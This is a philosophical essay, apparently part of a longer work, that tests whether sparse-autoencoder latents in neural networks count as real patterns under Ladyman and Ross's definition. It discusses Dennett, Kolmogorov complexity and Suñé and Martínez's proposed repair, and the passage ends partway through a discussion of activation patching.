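# Ladyman and Ross's test for real patterns, applied to features learned from neural networks

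## Learned features and the question of whether they are real

A neural network passes long lists of numbers from one layer to the next, and nobody chooses what the individual numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal workings, often use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the entries look meaningful. For example, one might be active on Korean text and on little else. Researchers disagree about whether such entries reveal something in the network or are only artifacts of the tool. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about whether beliefs, species and economies exist over and above the particles that make them up. James Ladyman and Don Ross hold that to exist is to be a real pattern, which is roughly a regularity that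 extends to cases nobody has yet observed and that no simpler description makes redundant. One can also try this test on dictionary entries.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word or part of a word, each of its neurons takes a numerical value, its activation. A layer of 512 neurons gives a list of 512 numbers, the activation vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with 512 axes. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to be active on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that is active for cat faces and for the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

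One proposed cause of mixed neurons is superposition. A network can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations (its own mixture of neurons) and only a few features are present at any moment. Superposition is probably not the whole cause. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still came out mixed. In the example they use to explain this, there are four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about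 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was and trained a second, smaller network on its activations. The decoder half of this network approximates each activation vector **x** as a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(**x**) is the strength with which entry i is active. The encoder half computes those strengths:

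$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

W_e is a matrix of learned weights, **b**_e is a list of learned offsets that act as thresholds, and ReLU is the function that replaces any negative number with zero. An entry is therefore exactly zero unless the activation vector gives it a high enough score. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the strengths and pushes most of them to zero. The directions must have length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Other sparsity rules also produce zeros, for instance by keeping the k largest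 strengths and setting the rest to zero.

An example with two neurons and three directions shows how the mechanism works and one way it can go wrong. Let the directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spread evenly around a circle, and let the encoder take the dot product of a vector with each. For the vector (2, 0), the results are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly, so two neurons can carry three features as long as only one is present at a time. Now suppose the features along the first two directions are both present, each with strength 2, so that their sum is (1, 1.73). The sparsity penalty applies to a total activation of 2 + 2 = 4 if the dictionary lists the two features separately, but only 2 if it has a single entry pointing along their sum, which reconstructs the vector just as well. If the two features often occur together,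 the penalty therefore pushes training towards the merged entry, even though the example assumes that the network has no merged feature.

### Latents and features

Bricken and colleagues use "feature" both for the directions they suppose a network has and for the entries of the dictionaries they train. Asking whether features are real requires a separate term for each. A latent is an entry in a learned dictionary, with its activation rule and direction. A feature is whatever a researcher thinks a latent picks out in the network.

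Nobody doubts that latents exist, since they are numbers in a file, but researchers choose how many there are. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from one 512-neuron layer, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. The network was the same each time, so counting latents does not tell us how many features it has. Two latents may correspond to one feature, a feature may have no latent, and a latent may correspond to nothing.

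Two of their design choices bear on whether the features are real. They avoided stronger methods of finding a dictionary, which search repeatedly for the best combination of entries, because these might extract structure that the network itself cannot use. They used a sparse autoencoder instead, which is about as simple as the network's own layers, so the network can plausibly separate whatever the autoencoder can. They also trained it on the activations alone, without reference to what the directions do to the network's output, so those effects remain available as independent evidence. They are agnostic about whether models are made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they think the recurrence of similar features across models suggests some existence beyond any one model. Later evidence points the other way, since dictionaries trained on the same activations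 from different random starting points do not fully agree.

### Patterns as compression

The philosophical side of the subject begins with beliefs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes most philosophers as thinking that beliefs must either exist outright, as viruses do, or be figments that brain science would eventually discard. Dennett wanted a milder view, and he approached it by asking the much simpler question of when a pattern in some data is really there.

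Dennett's example is a frame of 900 black and white dots, ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make a row of thick bars. Sending the frame dot by dot, as a bit map, takes 900 bits, far more than sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so nine stray dots add ninety bits to a short rule. With more noise, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the bit map and the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

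Dennett points out in a footnote that giving a frame a one-letter name and sending the letter does not compress it. The receiver needs a system that works for any frame, and names for all possible 900-dot frames would have to be 900 bits long. The same point applies to a learned dictionary. When twenty active latents describe an activation vector, the length of the description should include the dictionary that gives those latents their meaning.

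In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) compares descriptions of a sixteen-bit string, 0110111001101110. The length of a description is the length of its model plus one bit for each digit the model gets wrong. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for corrections, 12 in all. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 plus 2, or 10. Copying out the string takes 16. Gładziejewski correctly picks the second model as the best of these three. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, a model he does not list, which takes 8 bits and needs no corrections. This better pattern was there all along, as Dennett's definition allows, but comparing only the proposed models missed it.

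Dennett's best-known case is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs in ticks on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off or stays off. These rules determine everything that happens, yet some groups of cells behave like objects. The glider, for example, is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal.

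A single glider running for 400 ticks on an otherwise empty grid of a thousand by a thousand cells produces a raw record of 400 million entries. An observer who knows about gliders needs only its starting place, its heading and its rate of one diagonal step every four ticks to predict that it will end up a hundred cells across and a hundred down. The first frame and Conway's rule would also regenerate the whole record, but only after 400 million cell updates. Describing the pattern as a glider therefore saves computation as well as bits, and Dennett cares about both. However, predictions about gliders hold only if no stray debris gets in the way.

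Dennett allows that one body of data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both do better than chance, and for Dennett both patterns are real. He also thinks that rival accounts of one person's beliefs could make conflicting predictions, each with its own failures, and that no deeper fact would settle which was right. So two dictionaries that divide the same activations differently may both capture real patterns.

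An autoencoder's latents may also have sharp edges that the network's activations lack. Dennett printed a second set of frames that he made without any bars. He scattered black dots thickly around five centres and more thinly between them, then ran a crude contrast enhancer that gave small groups of neighbouring dots the colour of their majority. Bars with fairly clean edges appeared, and he argues that it can still be rational to describe those frames as bar code. An autoencoder's sparsity rule and threshold might similarly turn a smooth gradation in the activations into a clean on-off latent. But Dennett's enhancer changed the frames themselves, so anybody could find the edges on the page, whereas an autoencoder sharpens only the description and leaves the activations unchanged.

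### The rainforest, and a modest sense of "real"

Dennett's teacher W. V. Quine favoured what he called desert landscapes, meaning an inventory of the world with as little in it as possible. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman points out that if the only things that exist are the physical objects our best overall theory cannot do without, and sets of them, then most of what scientists study does not exist, including most of what physicists study. Because nobody yet has a complete fundamental physics, the list of what exists would at present be blank.

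Don Ross named the opposite view in *Rainforest Realism* (2000), a chapter in a collection on Dennett's philosophy. A rainforest realist accepts the objects of any science, however far from fundamental physics, as long as there is good reason to count them as real. In *Emerging into the rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2024) argue that viruses qualify because generalisations about them are so successful, and that a trout-turkey, a supposed single object made up of one trout and one turkey, does not. Such a combination can be described perfectly well, but nothing follows from the description that did not already follow from the trout and the turkey. Dictionary latents raise the same worry, because an autoencoder can produce a direction for almost anything. The merged entry in the two-neuron example is the same kind of combination as the trout-turkey.

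Franklin and Robertson set their own condition for counting something as real, which involves emergence. Ladyman and Ross stay closer to Dennett and ask whether the candidate is a real pattern, using "real" in a deliberately plain sense. Dennett sets aside the ultimate metaphysical status of things, electrons included, and argues only about whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity. At the end of his paper, he declines to call himself either a realist or an instrumentalist (someone for whom theories are only tools for prediction). Ladyman and Ross are blunter in the exchange that Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) published as *Protecting rainforest realism*, where they dismiss any special, fundamental sense of "exist" in which tables, which plainly exist, might not. Katherine Hawley, one of their critics there, complained with some justice that they are not always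 consistent, since their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go* treats individual things as real patterns in some places and as bookkeeping devices in others.

Even in the plain sense, not every supposed pattern counts as real. Astrologers also see rich patterns in events, but Dennett answers that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. He also doesn't require each real thing to have its own component. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences written there, whereas Dennett thinks it is enough that talk of beliefs predicts what people do. A feature in this sense need not be a neuron or any other part that an engineer could cut out of the network.

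Ladyman lists several ways the Game of Life can mislead here. It has a privileged bottom level, and its gliders appear in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept an object when it appears in several independent kinds of measurement. Neural networks fall somewhere between the Game of Life and ordinary scientific objects. Their activations can be inspected as fully as Conway's grid, but a feature should also be detectable elsewhere, especially in the network's output.

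Deciding whether a latent picks out something real, in the way that a glider or a virus is real, takes several steps. The first is to state Ladyman and Ross's definition exactly and, in places, repair it. Anyone who claims that a feature is real must then specify what the feature is, which data it is a pattern in, and how to measure the length of a description, because until then there is nothing to test. The next step is to test whether the feature supports correct predictions about new inputs, and whether something simpler, such as the presence of a particular word, already provides everything it adds. Only then can one judge the most disputed features, which appear in a single training run, model or dataset and nowhere else.

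## Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern, and its repair

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, Ladyman and Ross define a real pattern in two clauses. Call the candidate pattern P, and call the data in which someone claims to have found it the reference data, D. P is real if and only if:

1. P is projectible; and
2. P has a model that carries information about D in an encoding with less logical depth than D's bit map, and no physically possible device could compute D from information about another real pattern with less logical depth than P.

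Roughly, P must support calculations about unobserved cases and describe D more compactly than the raw record does, and nothing simpler may do both. D can be any data, and P needs to satisfy clause 2 for only one D. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez explain the definition's terms one at a time, then argue that clause 2 doesn't serve its purpose and propose a replacement.

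The definition uses the word "model" for two practical reasons. Computations work on strings of symbols, so anyone who applies the definition must first write the pattern down as a string. And for some patterns, such as the interior of the Sun, a model may be all that scientists have. The definition contains the phrase "real pattern", but this doesn't make it circular. The rival pattern in clause 2 must have less logical depth than P, and logical depth is a whole number of computing steps, so a chain of ever shallower rivals must end.

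### Projection

For Ladyman and Ross, x projects y if one can calculate y from x, so x must contain everything the calculation needs. Suppose x gives the positions and velocities of several bodies in space today, and y gives the position and velocity of one of them a year from now. Then x projects y if one can calculate y by solving the equations of gravity. A pattern, such as these equations, is projectible if it makes such calculations possible for many unobserved values of x.

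Ladyman and Ross mention unobserved cases to exclude a computer that just contains the rule "given x, output y". For example, on a Game of Life grid of a thousand by a thousand cells whose edges wrap round, someone could list, for each starting cell, where a glider heading down and to the right will be after 400 ticks. Naming one of the million cells takes about 20 bits, so the list takes about 20 million bits. It is always right, but only because someone put every answer in it. The rule "a hundred across and a hundred down" gives the same answers in a few dozen bits and also works on a bigger grid.

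Suñé and Martínez object that requiring many cases does not exclude the list. Many inputs written one after another are a single long input, and their outputs are a single long output, so a computer could still compute the outputs from the inputs in a single step. They restrict the computer instead. On their reading, x projects y if a very simple computer outputs y when it runs x as its program. Anyone who uses the list then has to include it in x, where its 20 million bits count towards the length.

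This rules out lists but not accidents. Aames (2021), in *Real Pattern Emergence*, imagines a fair die that comes up six on each of its first ten throws. "Ten sixes" describes the record exactly but doesn't help predict the next throw. The probability of such a run is only about one in 60 million, but Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors, and 8 billion sets of ten throws would contain about 130 such runs on average. So even a short description has to work on cases outside the record.

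### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman used the word "projectible" before Ladyman and Ross did, in a different sense. He invented the colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if such evidence entitles us to apply it to new cases, and he wanted to know why "green" qualifies and "grue" does not. He answered that people have a much longer record of making predictions with "green".

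Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't help us choose between hypotheses that fit all the data so far. Whether a pattern is projectible in their sense depends on what the unobserved cases are actually like, so a pattern can be projectible or not without anybody knowing. For example, anyone can calculate from "all emeralds are grue" that an emerald first examined in 2051 will be blue, but this doesn't show whether the hypothesis is projectible. Assuming that it isn't, the reason, for Ladyman and Ross, is that the emerald turns out to be green.

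Preferring the shorter hypothesis does not help much either. "Grue" is longer to define in English because its definition mentions a date, but in a language with basic words for grue and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would mention the date instead. Suñé and Martínez point out that the length of the shortest program for a string changes by at most a constant from one programming language to another. That constant matters little for strings of hundreds of megabytes, but it could outweigh the few words that separate green from grue. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, reports that many philosophers think "green" is simply better than "grue" at marking objective similarities, but Ladyman and Ross's two clauses contain no such ranking of predicates.

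The same difficulty can arise with a latent. If it is active on all the Korean text in a sample and on nothing else there, its activations fit both the label "Korean" and the label "Korean in this sample, Thai everywhere else". Testing the latent on new text can rule out the second label, but not every label of this kind.

### Prediction as a test and as an explanation

None of the critics in the 2010 symposium (Stanford and colleagues) discussed compression or logical depth, but two of P. Kyle Stanford's objections bear on projection. Ladyman and Ross claim that successful theories describe the world's modal structure, meaning relations of necessity, possibility and probability among phenomena, and that this is why such theories sometimes predict things nobody had seen. Stanford argued that calling a regularity modal just means that it would continue to hold in untested circumstances. If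 so, saying that a theory describes modal structure only restates its success in new cases and does not explain it.

Ladyman and Ross replied that belief in modal structure affects how scientists work. It gives them a reason to recover old laws within new theories, as Einstein did when he kept Poisson's equation for gravity as a limiting case of general relativity, while belief in observed regularities alone does not. This reply gives a motive for holding the belief but doesn't explain why predictions succeed, so Stanford seems to be right that the reality of a pattern doesn't explain its success. Projection can still serve as a test, but we shouldn't say that a latent predicts well on new text because it is a real pattern, since predicting well is part of what makes it one.

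Stanford's other objection concerns a false theory that made a successful prediction. J. F. Meckel thought that embryos pass through the adult forms of their ancestors, so he predicted that human embryos must have gill slits at some stage. Experiments later confirmed the prediction, but biologists now hold that human embryos resemble the embryos of related animals, not the adults. Ladyman and Ross answered that such theories over-generalise from a limited range of observations and do not describe structure. This answer is too convenient if it can be given only after a theory has failed. Clause 1 offers a better defence, because it requires success in many unobserved cases, and Meckel's theory got only some of them right. For the same reason, a latent needs more than one striking success to count as a real pattern.

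### Logical depth and the bit map

Clause 2 compares D's bit map with the encoding that P provides by their logical depth, a measure Charles Bennett introduced. A string's logical depth is the number of steps its shortest program takes to output it. A million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, have no program much shorter than the list itself, and that program only has to copy the list out, which takes about a million steps. The string "01" repeated half a million times has a very short program that also takes about a million steps, so both strings are shallow. The first million binary digits of π are deep by comparison, because a short program can produce them only after a great deal of arithmetic.

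"Less logical depth than the bit map" is ambiguous, and neither reading gives Ladyman and Ross the test they need. It could refer to the work of recovering D from the encoding. But no program can write out a million digits in fewer than a million steps, and copying the bit map takes only about that many, so no encoding could do better and no pattern would be real. It could instead refer to the depth of the encoding itself, as a string. "Print 01 half a million times" is short and takes few steps to output, so it passes, as it should. But the first 900,000 of a million coin tosses also pass, because they carry information about the whole record and have a depth of about 900,000, even though coin tosses have no pattern. A random string is as shallow as a repetitive one, so comparing depths cannot replace comparing lengths.

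### Simpler rivals and possible computers

The rest of clause 2 is meant to exclude redundant patterns. Aames illustrates this with an example that Ladyman and Ross take from Dennett. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it prefers the room to be 68 degrees, believes that it is 64, and so decides to turn on the furnace. But a simple rule for a switch predicts exactly the same behaviour, so the thermostat's beliefs are dispensable. A chess-playing computer's next move, however, is far harder, and perhaps impossible, to predict without attributing beliefs and preferences to the computer.

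"Redundant" has a narrow meaning here. Ladyman and Ross also use "indexical redundancy" for patterns that observers in many different places can measure, and that kind of redundancy does not count against a pattern.

How hard something is to predict depends on who is predicting. Ladyman and Ross thought that Dennett's standard depended on how much error an observer will tolerate. They wanted one that applies to all observers, so they refer to any physically possible device. According to Aames, they use Landauer's principle to calculate the least energy a computation could need, and the computation is possible only if that much energy is available. He objects that nobody knows the total energy of the universe, which may be zero, and that using the energy of one region, such as the solar system, would be as arbitrary as using the abilities of humans.

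McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects instead that the phrase "physically possible" brings in present-day physics, when the definition is meant to find out which structures the world contains. Paul Humphreys similarly complained in the 2010 symposium that Ladyman and Ross give fundamental physics too much authority over sciences that manage without it. They answered that they expect physics only to constrain how information about anything can reach an observer, not to explain chairs. This partly answers McAllister, because a limit on observers assumes much less than a list of what exists. It does not help with Aames's objection, since somebody still has to choose the limit. The choice hardly matters for a neural network on existing hardware, because the simpler rivals that a researcher would consider, such as the presence of a particular word, are all easy to compute.

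### The definition in Kolmogorov complexity

Suñé and Martínez leave out the physically possible device and replace logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which most philosophers who write about real patterns already use. K(D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it can use P as an input. If D is a recording of a conversation and P is a library of statistics about speech, K(D|P) will often be smaller than K(D). The difference is the information that P carries about D:

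$$I(D:P) = K(D) - K(D|P)$$

In these terms, they restate Ladyman and Ross's definition as follows. P is real if and only if there is a dataset D such that:

1. I(D:P) > 0; and
2. there is no Q such that K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P).

K(D|Q) = 0, up to a small constant, means that Q projects D. P must carry some information about D, and no simpler string may yield all of D. The restatement has no condition about unobserved cases, so a lucky run of sixes could satisfy it if D contained only those throws. The original requirement of projectibility is therefore still needed.

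P has to carry only some information about D, whereas a rival has to supply all of it. Suñé and Martínez think that Ladyman and Ross had good reasons for both choices. If a rival needed to carry only some information, any simpler but less informative string would make P redundant. P itself needs to carry only some because scientists often accept patterns that fall far short of reconstructing the data. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the letter pair CG is unusually common, although nobody could reconstruct a genome just from knowing where they are.

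Algorithmic information theory does have a method for finding the best model of a whole string. One looks for a set S of strings of which D is a typical member, describes S, and then gives D's position in a list of the members. This takes K(S) + log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members, and for the best S this equals K(D) up to a constant. For Dennett's frame of 900 dots with nine stray dots, S could be all the frames that differ from the clean bars in exactly nine places. There are about 10²¹ such frames, so D's position takes about 70 bits.

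S captures the bars, and the position captures the noise. Suñé and Martínez do not think this gives an account of patterns, partly because it models every regularity in D at once. It would also discard accidents that scientists treat as part of a pattern. In some regions of the worm *C. elegans*'s genome, clusters of the DNA letters A and T recur about every ten letters. The interval might be ten instead of twenty partly by chance, but it is part of the pattern that geneticists study.

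McAllister rejects the attempt to separate real patterns from the rest. He counts any string as a pattern in D if adding a suitable remainder to it gives D. Every string of the right length qualifies, because the remainder can be anything, so he concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. But an unrelated random string P does not shorten the program for D, so I(D:P) is zero and P is not a pattern in D in Suñé and Martínez's sense. McAllister also argues that when a pattern fits new data less well than old data, this shows only that the pattern comes with more noise than people thought, and that any cutoff would be arbitrary. Requiring P to carry some information about D is not an arbitrary cutoff, though in practice few measurements will be exactly zero.

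He also makes an objection in the opposite direction, that clause 2 allows only one real pattern in each dataset. If two patterns encode the same data, he argues, the one with less logical depth disqualifies the other. This would follow if a rival could use its own list of corrections without adding to its length, since any pattern together with all its corrections yields D. On Suñé and Martínez's reading, the corrections count towards the rival's length, and they show that far too many patterns can then pass together.

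### The padded string

Their counterexample begins with three random strings of 200 MB each, A₁, A₂ and A₃, where a megabyte is a million bytes. Joining them gives a 600 MB string, A. The dataset D is two copies of A, one after the other, so it is 1,200 MB long:

$$D = A_1A_2A_3\,A_1A_2A_3$$

Because A is random, no program much shorter than 600 MB can output it, and K(D) is only slightly more than 600 MB. A is plainly a real pattern in D. Given A as input, a program only has to write it twice to output D. Suñé and Martínez's program for this is about 54 bytes long, so A carries nearly 600 MB of information about D. No simpler string could yield all of D, so A also passes the redundancy condition.

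Suppose that researchers have discovered only that A₁ occurs twice. A program that takes A₁ as input must contain A₂ and A₃ in full, so K(D|A₁) is about 400 MB and A₁ carries about 200 MB of information. A₁ too is simpler than anything that yields all of D, so it passes. Suñé and Martínez welcome this result because they think geneticists are in a similar position with genomes.

The problem is that a pattern padded with noise can still count as real. Let Q be A₁ followed by 200 MB of random digits. A program given Q can discard the second half and proceed as it did with A₁, so K(D|Q) is about 400 MB, and Q carries as much information about D as A₁ does. Q is 400 MB long, which is still less than the 600 MB needed to produce all of D. It therefore counts as real, even though half of it has nothing to do with D. One megabyte of A₁ followed by 598 MB of noise would also pass.

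Ladyman and Ross meant clause 2 to exclude cases like this. It fails because it compares P only with alternatives that could replace the entire dataset, not with one such as A₁, which does exactly what Q does at half the length.

### Suñé and Martínez's repair

One might try to fix this by discarding the longer of any two strings that carry information about D. That would remove Q, but it would also remove A₁ as soon as anyone found the first half of A₂, which is shorter and concerns a different part of D. The condition has to depend on which information a string carries as well as how much. Information theorists do not have an agreed way to measure this in general, but Suñé and Martínez found that conditional complexity is enough here. They call a pattern Q that carries information about D dispensable if there is another pattern P such that:

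1. K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P); and
2. K(P) < K(Q).

In words, adding Q to a program that already has P as an input does not make the program shorter, and P is simpler than Q. Suñé and Martínez count a pattern as real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable.

The padded string now fails. Let P be A₁. Q contains only A₁ and digits that do not occur in D, so a program that already has A₁ as an input gains nothing from Q, and both sides of condition 1 are about 400 MB. In condition 2, A₁ has a complexity of 200 MB and Q has 400 MB. Q would fail even with a single megabyte of noise, because A₁ would still be less complex. The thermostat's beliefs fail in the same way, because a longer account of what the thermostat wants adds nothing once someone has the rule for the switch.

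Suñé and Martínez use Kolmogorov complexity, which has the drawback of ignoring computing time. In the Game of Life, a program that has Conway's rule and the first frame gains only speed from also having the law of the glider's motion, but speed was part of what Dennett valued in the concept. Under the repaired definition, that law might be dispensable, depending on which of two very short descriptions is a few bits shorter. Suñé and Martínez say that readers can substitute logical depth throughout their paper, but all their examples are shallow strings, for which the choice makes no difference. The choice probably matters for latents, because researchers want features partly to avoid following every step of a network's arithmetic.

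### Fragments

Suñé and Martínez say that long pieces of A are intuitively real patterns, but they do not discuss how short a piece can be and still count as one. Let B be the first half of A₁. B is a random string of 100 MB, and all of it occurs in D, so it carries 100 MB of information about D. B would be dispensable only if there were a simpler pattern P to which B added nothing. P would then have to carry at least 100 MB of information about D. But P's complexity would be less than 100 MB, and no string can carry more information than its own complexity. So B is not dispensable. The same argument works for a tenth of A₁, or for any other string made up entirely of information about D, unless the string is so short that the small constants matter.

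| String | Its own complexity | K(D given the string) | Sum | Real when restated? | Real after the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | about 0 | 600 MB | yes | yes |
| A₁ | 200 MB | 400 MB | 600 MB | yes | yes |
| Q (A₁ with 200 MB of noise) | 400 MB | 400 MB | 800 MB | yes | no |
| B (first half of A₁) | 100 MB | 500 MB | 600 MB | yes | yes |

Padding adds 200 MB to the total length of D's description, while a fragment leaves the total unchanged, because the program has to supply whatever the fragment omits.

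The larger pattern cannot rule out the fragment either. A program that already has A gains nothing from adding B, but A is more complex than B, and only a simpler pattern can make another dispensable. Suñé and Martínez say they aim to admit only the patterns that a full reconstruction of D requires. Yet A alone is enough to reconstruct D, and A₁ and B both pass the test. The repair guarantees something weaker, that no real pattern has a simpler substitute carrying all the same information. This is still useful, and it means that a latent could be real without capturing the whole of some larger pattern in a network.

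Two patterns of equal complexity can also both survive. Suppose we change every 0 in A to 1 and every 1 to 0. A program can compute D from the new string as easily as from A, since it only has to change the digits back. The new string's complexity is also within a few bytes of A's. Neither string is simpler, so neither makes the other dispensable. If two dictionaries describe the same activations equally well and at the same length, the repaired definition gives no reason to prefer one, even if their latents look quite different.

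More worryingly, fragments of noise pass too. If D is a million coin tosses, the first half of them carries half a million bits of information about D, and nothing simpler carries the same information. So under the repaired definition, there are real patterns in data that Dennett would describe as having none. Suñé and Martínez say that by "pattern" they mean something that makes data compressible, but their formal condition requires only that P carry information, and it doesn't count the length of P when a program uses P as an input. If one counts that length, the description takes half a million bits for P and half a million for the rest, which is no shorter than the bit map. Projection guards against this too, since past coin tosses do not help anyone predict new ones.

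A researcher applying the repaired definition to a latent should therefore keep Ladyman and Ross's requirement that P project to unobserved cases, and should also count the latent's own length. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so the researcher has to choose a practical measure of length in its place. The choice of D needs as much care, because a random string counts as a real pattern in a dataset made by writing that string twice.

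## Fixing what the feature is, what data it describes and what counts as shorter

Ladyman and Ross's definition is about a string P and a dataset D, but a latent doesn't come with either. Applying the definition requires deciding what to write down as the feature, which data it is supposed to be a pattern in, and how to measure length. Nobody seems to have published an application to individual latents, so there are no conventions to follow. A latent can pass under some of these choices and fail under others.

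### What to write down as the feature

Suppose a dictionary for a layer of 512 neurons has a latent that is active on Korean text. Its decoder direction is a list of 512 numbers. Its firing rule, which turns an activation vector into a strength, consists of 512 encoder weights and a threshold. A researcher has probably also given the latent a label, such as "Korean text". People use the word "feature" for all three, and any of them could be P. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing, as philosophers do, between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that carries the information) and its content (what the information is about). The direction and the firing rule describe a vehicle and the label describes a content, so evidence for the label isn't automatically evidence for the rule, or vice versa.

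The direction alone is a poor candidate because it doesn't predict anything. One can calculate how far a vector extends along any direction, including a random one. The firing rule alone can't be wrong, because it implies that the latent will be active whenever its score is above the threshold, which is true by definition. Together they make a prediction that can be wrong. If the rule gives a strength of 4, then four times the direction should be a good part of the activation vector, which one can check by subtracting it and seeing how much is left. The rule and the direction together are therefore the best default for P. They take up about a kilobyte at 8 bits per number.

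A label such as "Korean text" looks much shorter, at eleven characters or 88 bits, but a computer can't use it without a program for recognising Korean. That program can be short. Most Korean characters occupy one continuous block in the standard numbering of characters, so the program only has to check whether a character's number lies between two limits. "Sarcastic remark" is nearly as short a label, but a program that recognises sarcasm might need a language model. Counting only the letters of the label repeats the mistake in Dennett's example of sending a one-letter name for a whole frame of dots.

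Labels also raise the question of what exactly a feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes something represent cats and not dogs, or cat-shaped things. The labels "Korean text" and "Korean characters" fit our latent equally well until someone tests it on Korean written in the Latin alphabet. If two labels agreed on every possible text, there would be no reason to treat them as different candidates. McAllister gives the example of some nineteenth-century physicists who thought that a magnet moving past a conductor and a conductor moving past a magnet produced currents in two different ways. Einstein abandoned the distinction in 1905 because the measurements were the same in both cases.

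Researchers also have to choose how broad a candidate to test. A larger dictionary might replace the Korean latent with several narrower ones, such as one for Korean news and one for Korean chat. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers lack a principled way to choose between such dictionaries, and they doubt that there has to be one correct choice. Biologists describe both how a neuron fires and how ion channels open and close to produce the firing, without treating either description as the true one. The comparison is limited, because ion channels explain how a neuron fires, while the narrow latents only divide up the broad latent's cases. It still suggests treating the broad latent and each narrow one as separate candidates, any number of which might pass.

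### Patterns in text, activations and outputs

"Korean text" picks out a real pattern in text, because Korean has regularities that make it easier to compress than random characters. Those regularities would exist even if nobody had ever built a neural network, so if the claim is about a network, the data D can't just be the text.

The same issue came up in a debate about grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models have learned a good deal of grammar, and that grammatical notions such as "subject" are real patterns in Dennett's sense. Some of their evidence comes from pairs of sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives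 the grammatical verb the higher probability in all but a few such cases.

In a commentary published with the article, Nefdt and Ladyman (the same Ladyman) ask whether these are patterns in linguistic outputs or in cognition. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky look for grammar in the mind, whereas computational linguists have always studied what people say and write. They also think the comparison with the Game of Life may be upside down, because Conway's simple rules are at the bottom and the complicated objects appear above them, while Futrell and Mahowald put simple grammatical categories above messy circuitry.

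Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to the commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. We believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief, yet talk about beliefs predicts what people do. This is a fair answer about the Game of Life, but it leaves the patterns mostly in behaviour. That may be enough for grammar but not for a feature, because a researcher who reports a feature usually means that something exists in a particular layer, and networks that work quite differently inside could produce the same outputs.

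Using the activations as D brings in the inside of the network, but the network computes its activations from the text, so some of the text's regularities will turn up in them whether or not the network uses those regularities. Millière, in another of the commentaries, thinks that too many statistical regularities count as real patterns, and that we should ask which algorithms a network carries out. To test this, researchers can copy part of the network's activations from one run into another. For example, they could run a model on "The key to the cabinet", replace the part of its activations that seems to encode number with the same part from a run on "The keys to the cabinet", and see whether the model now prefers "are". A record of many such swaps and their results is a dataset. A candidate pattern shortens it by predicting the results, which it can hardly do unless the network uses the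 part in question.

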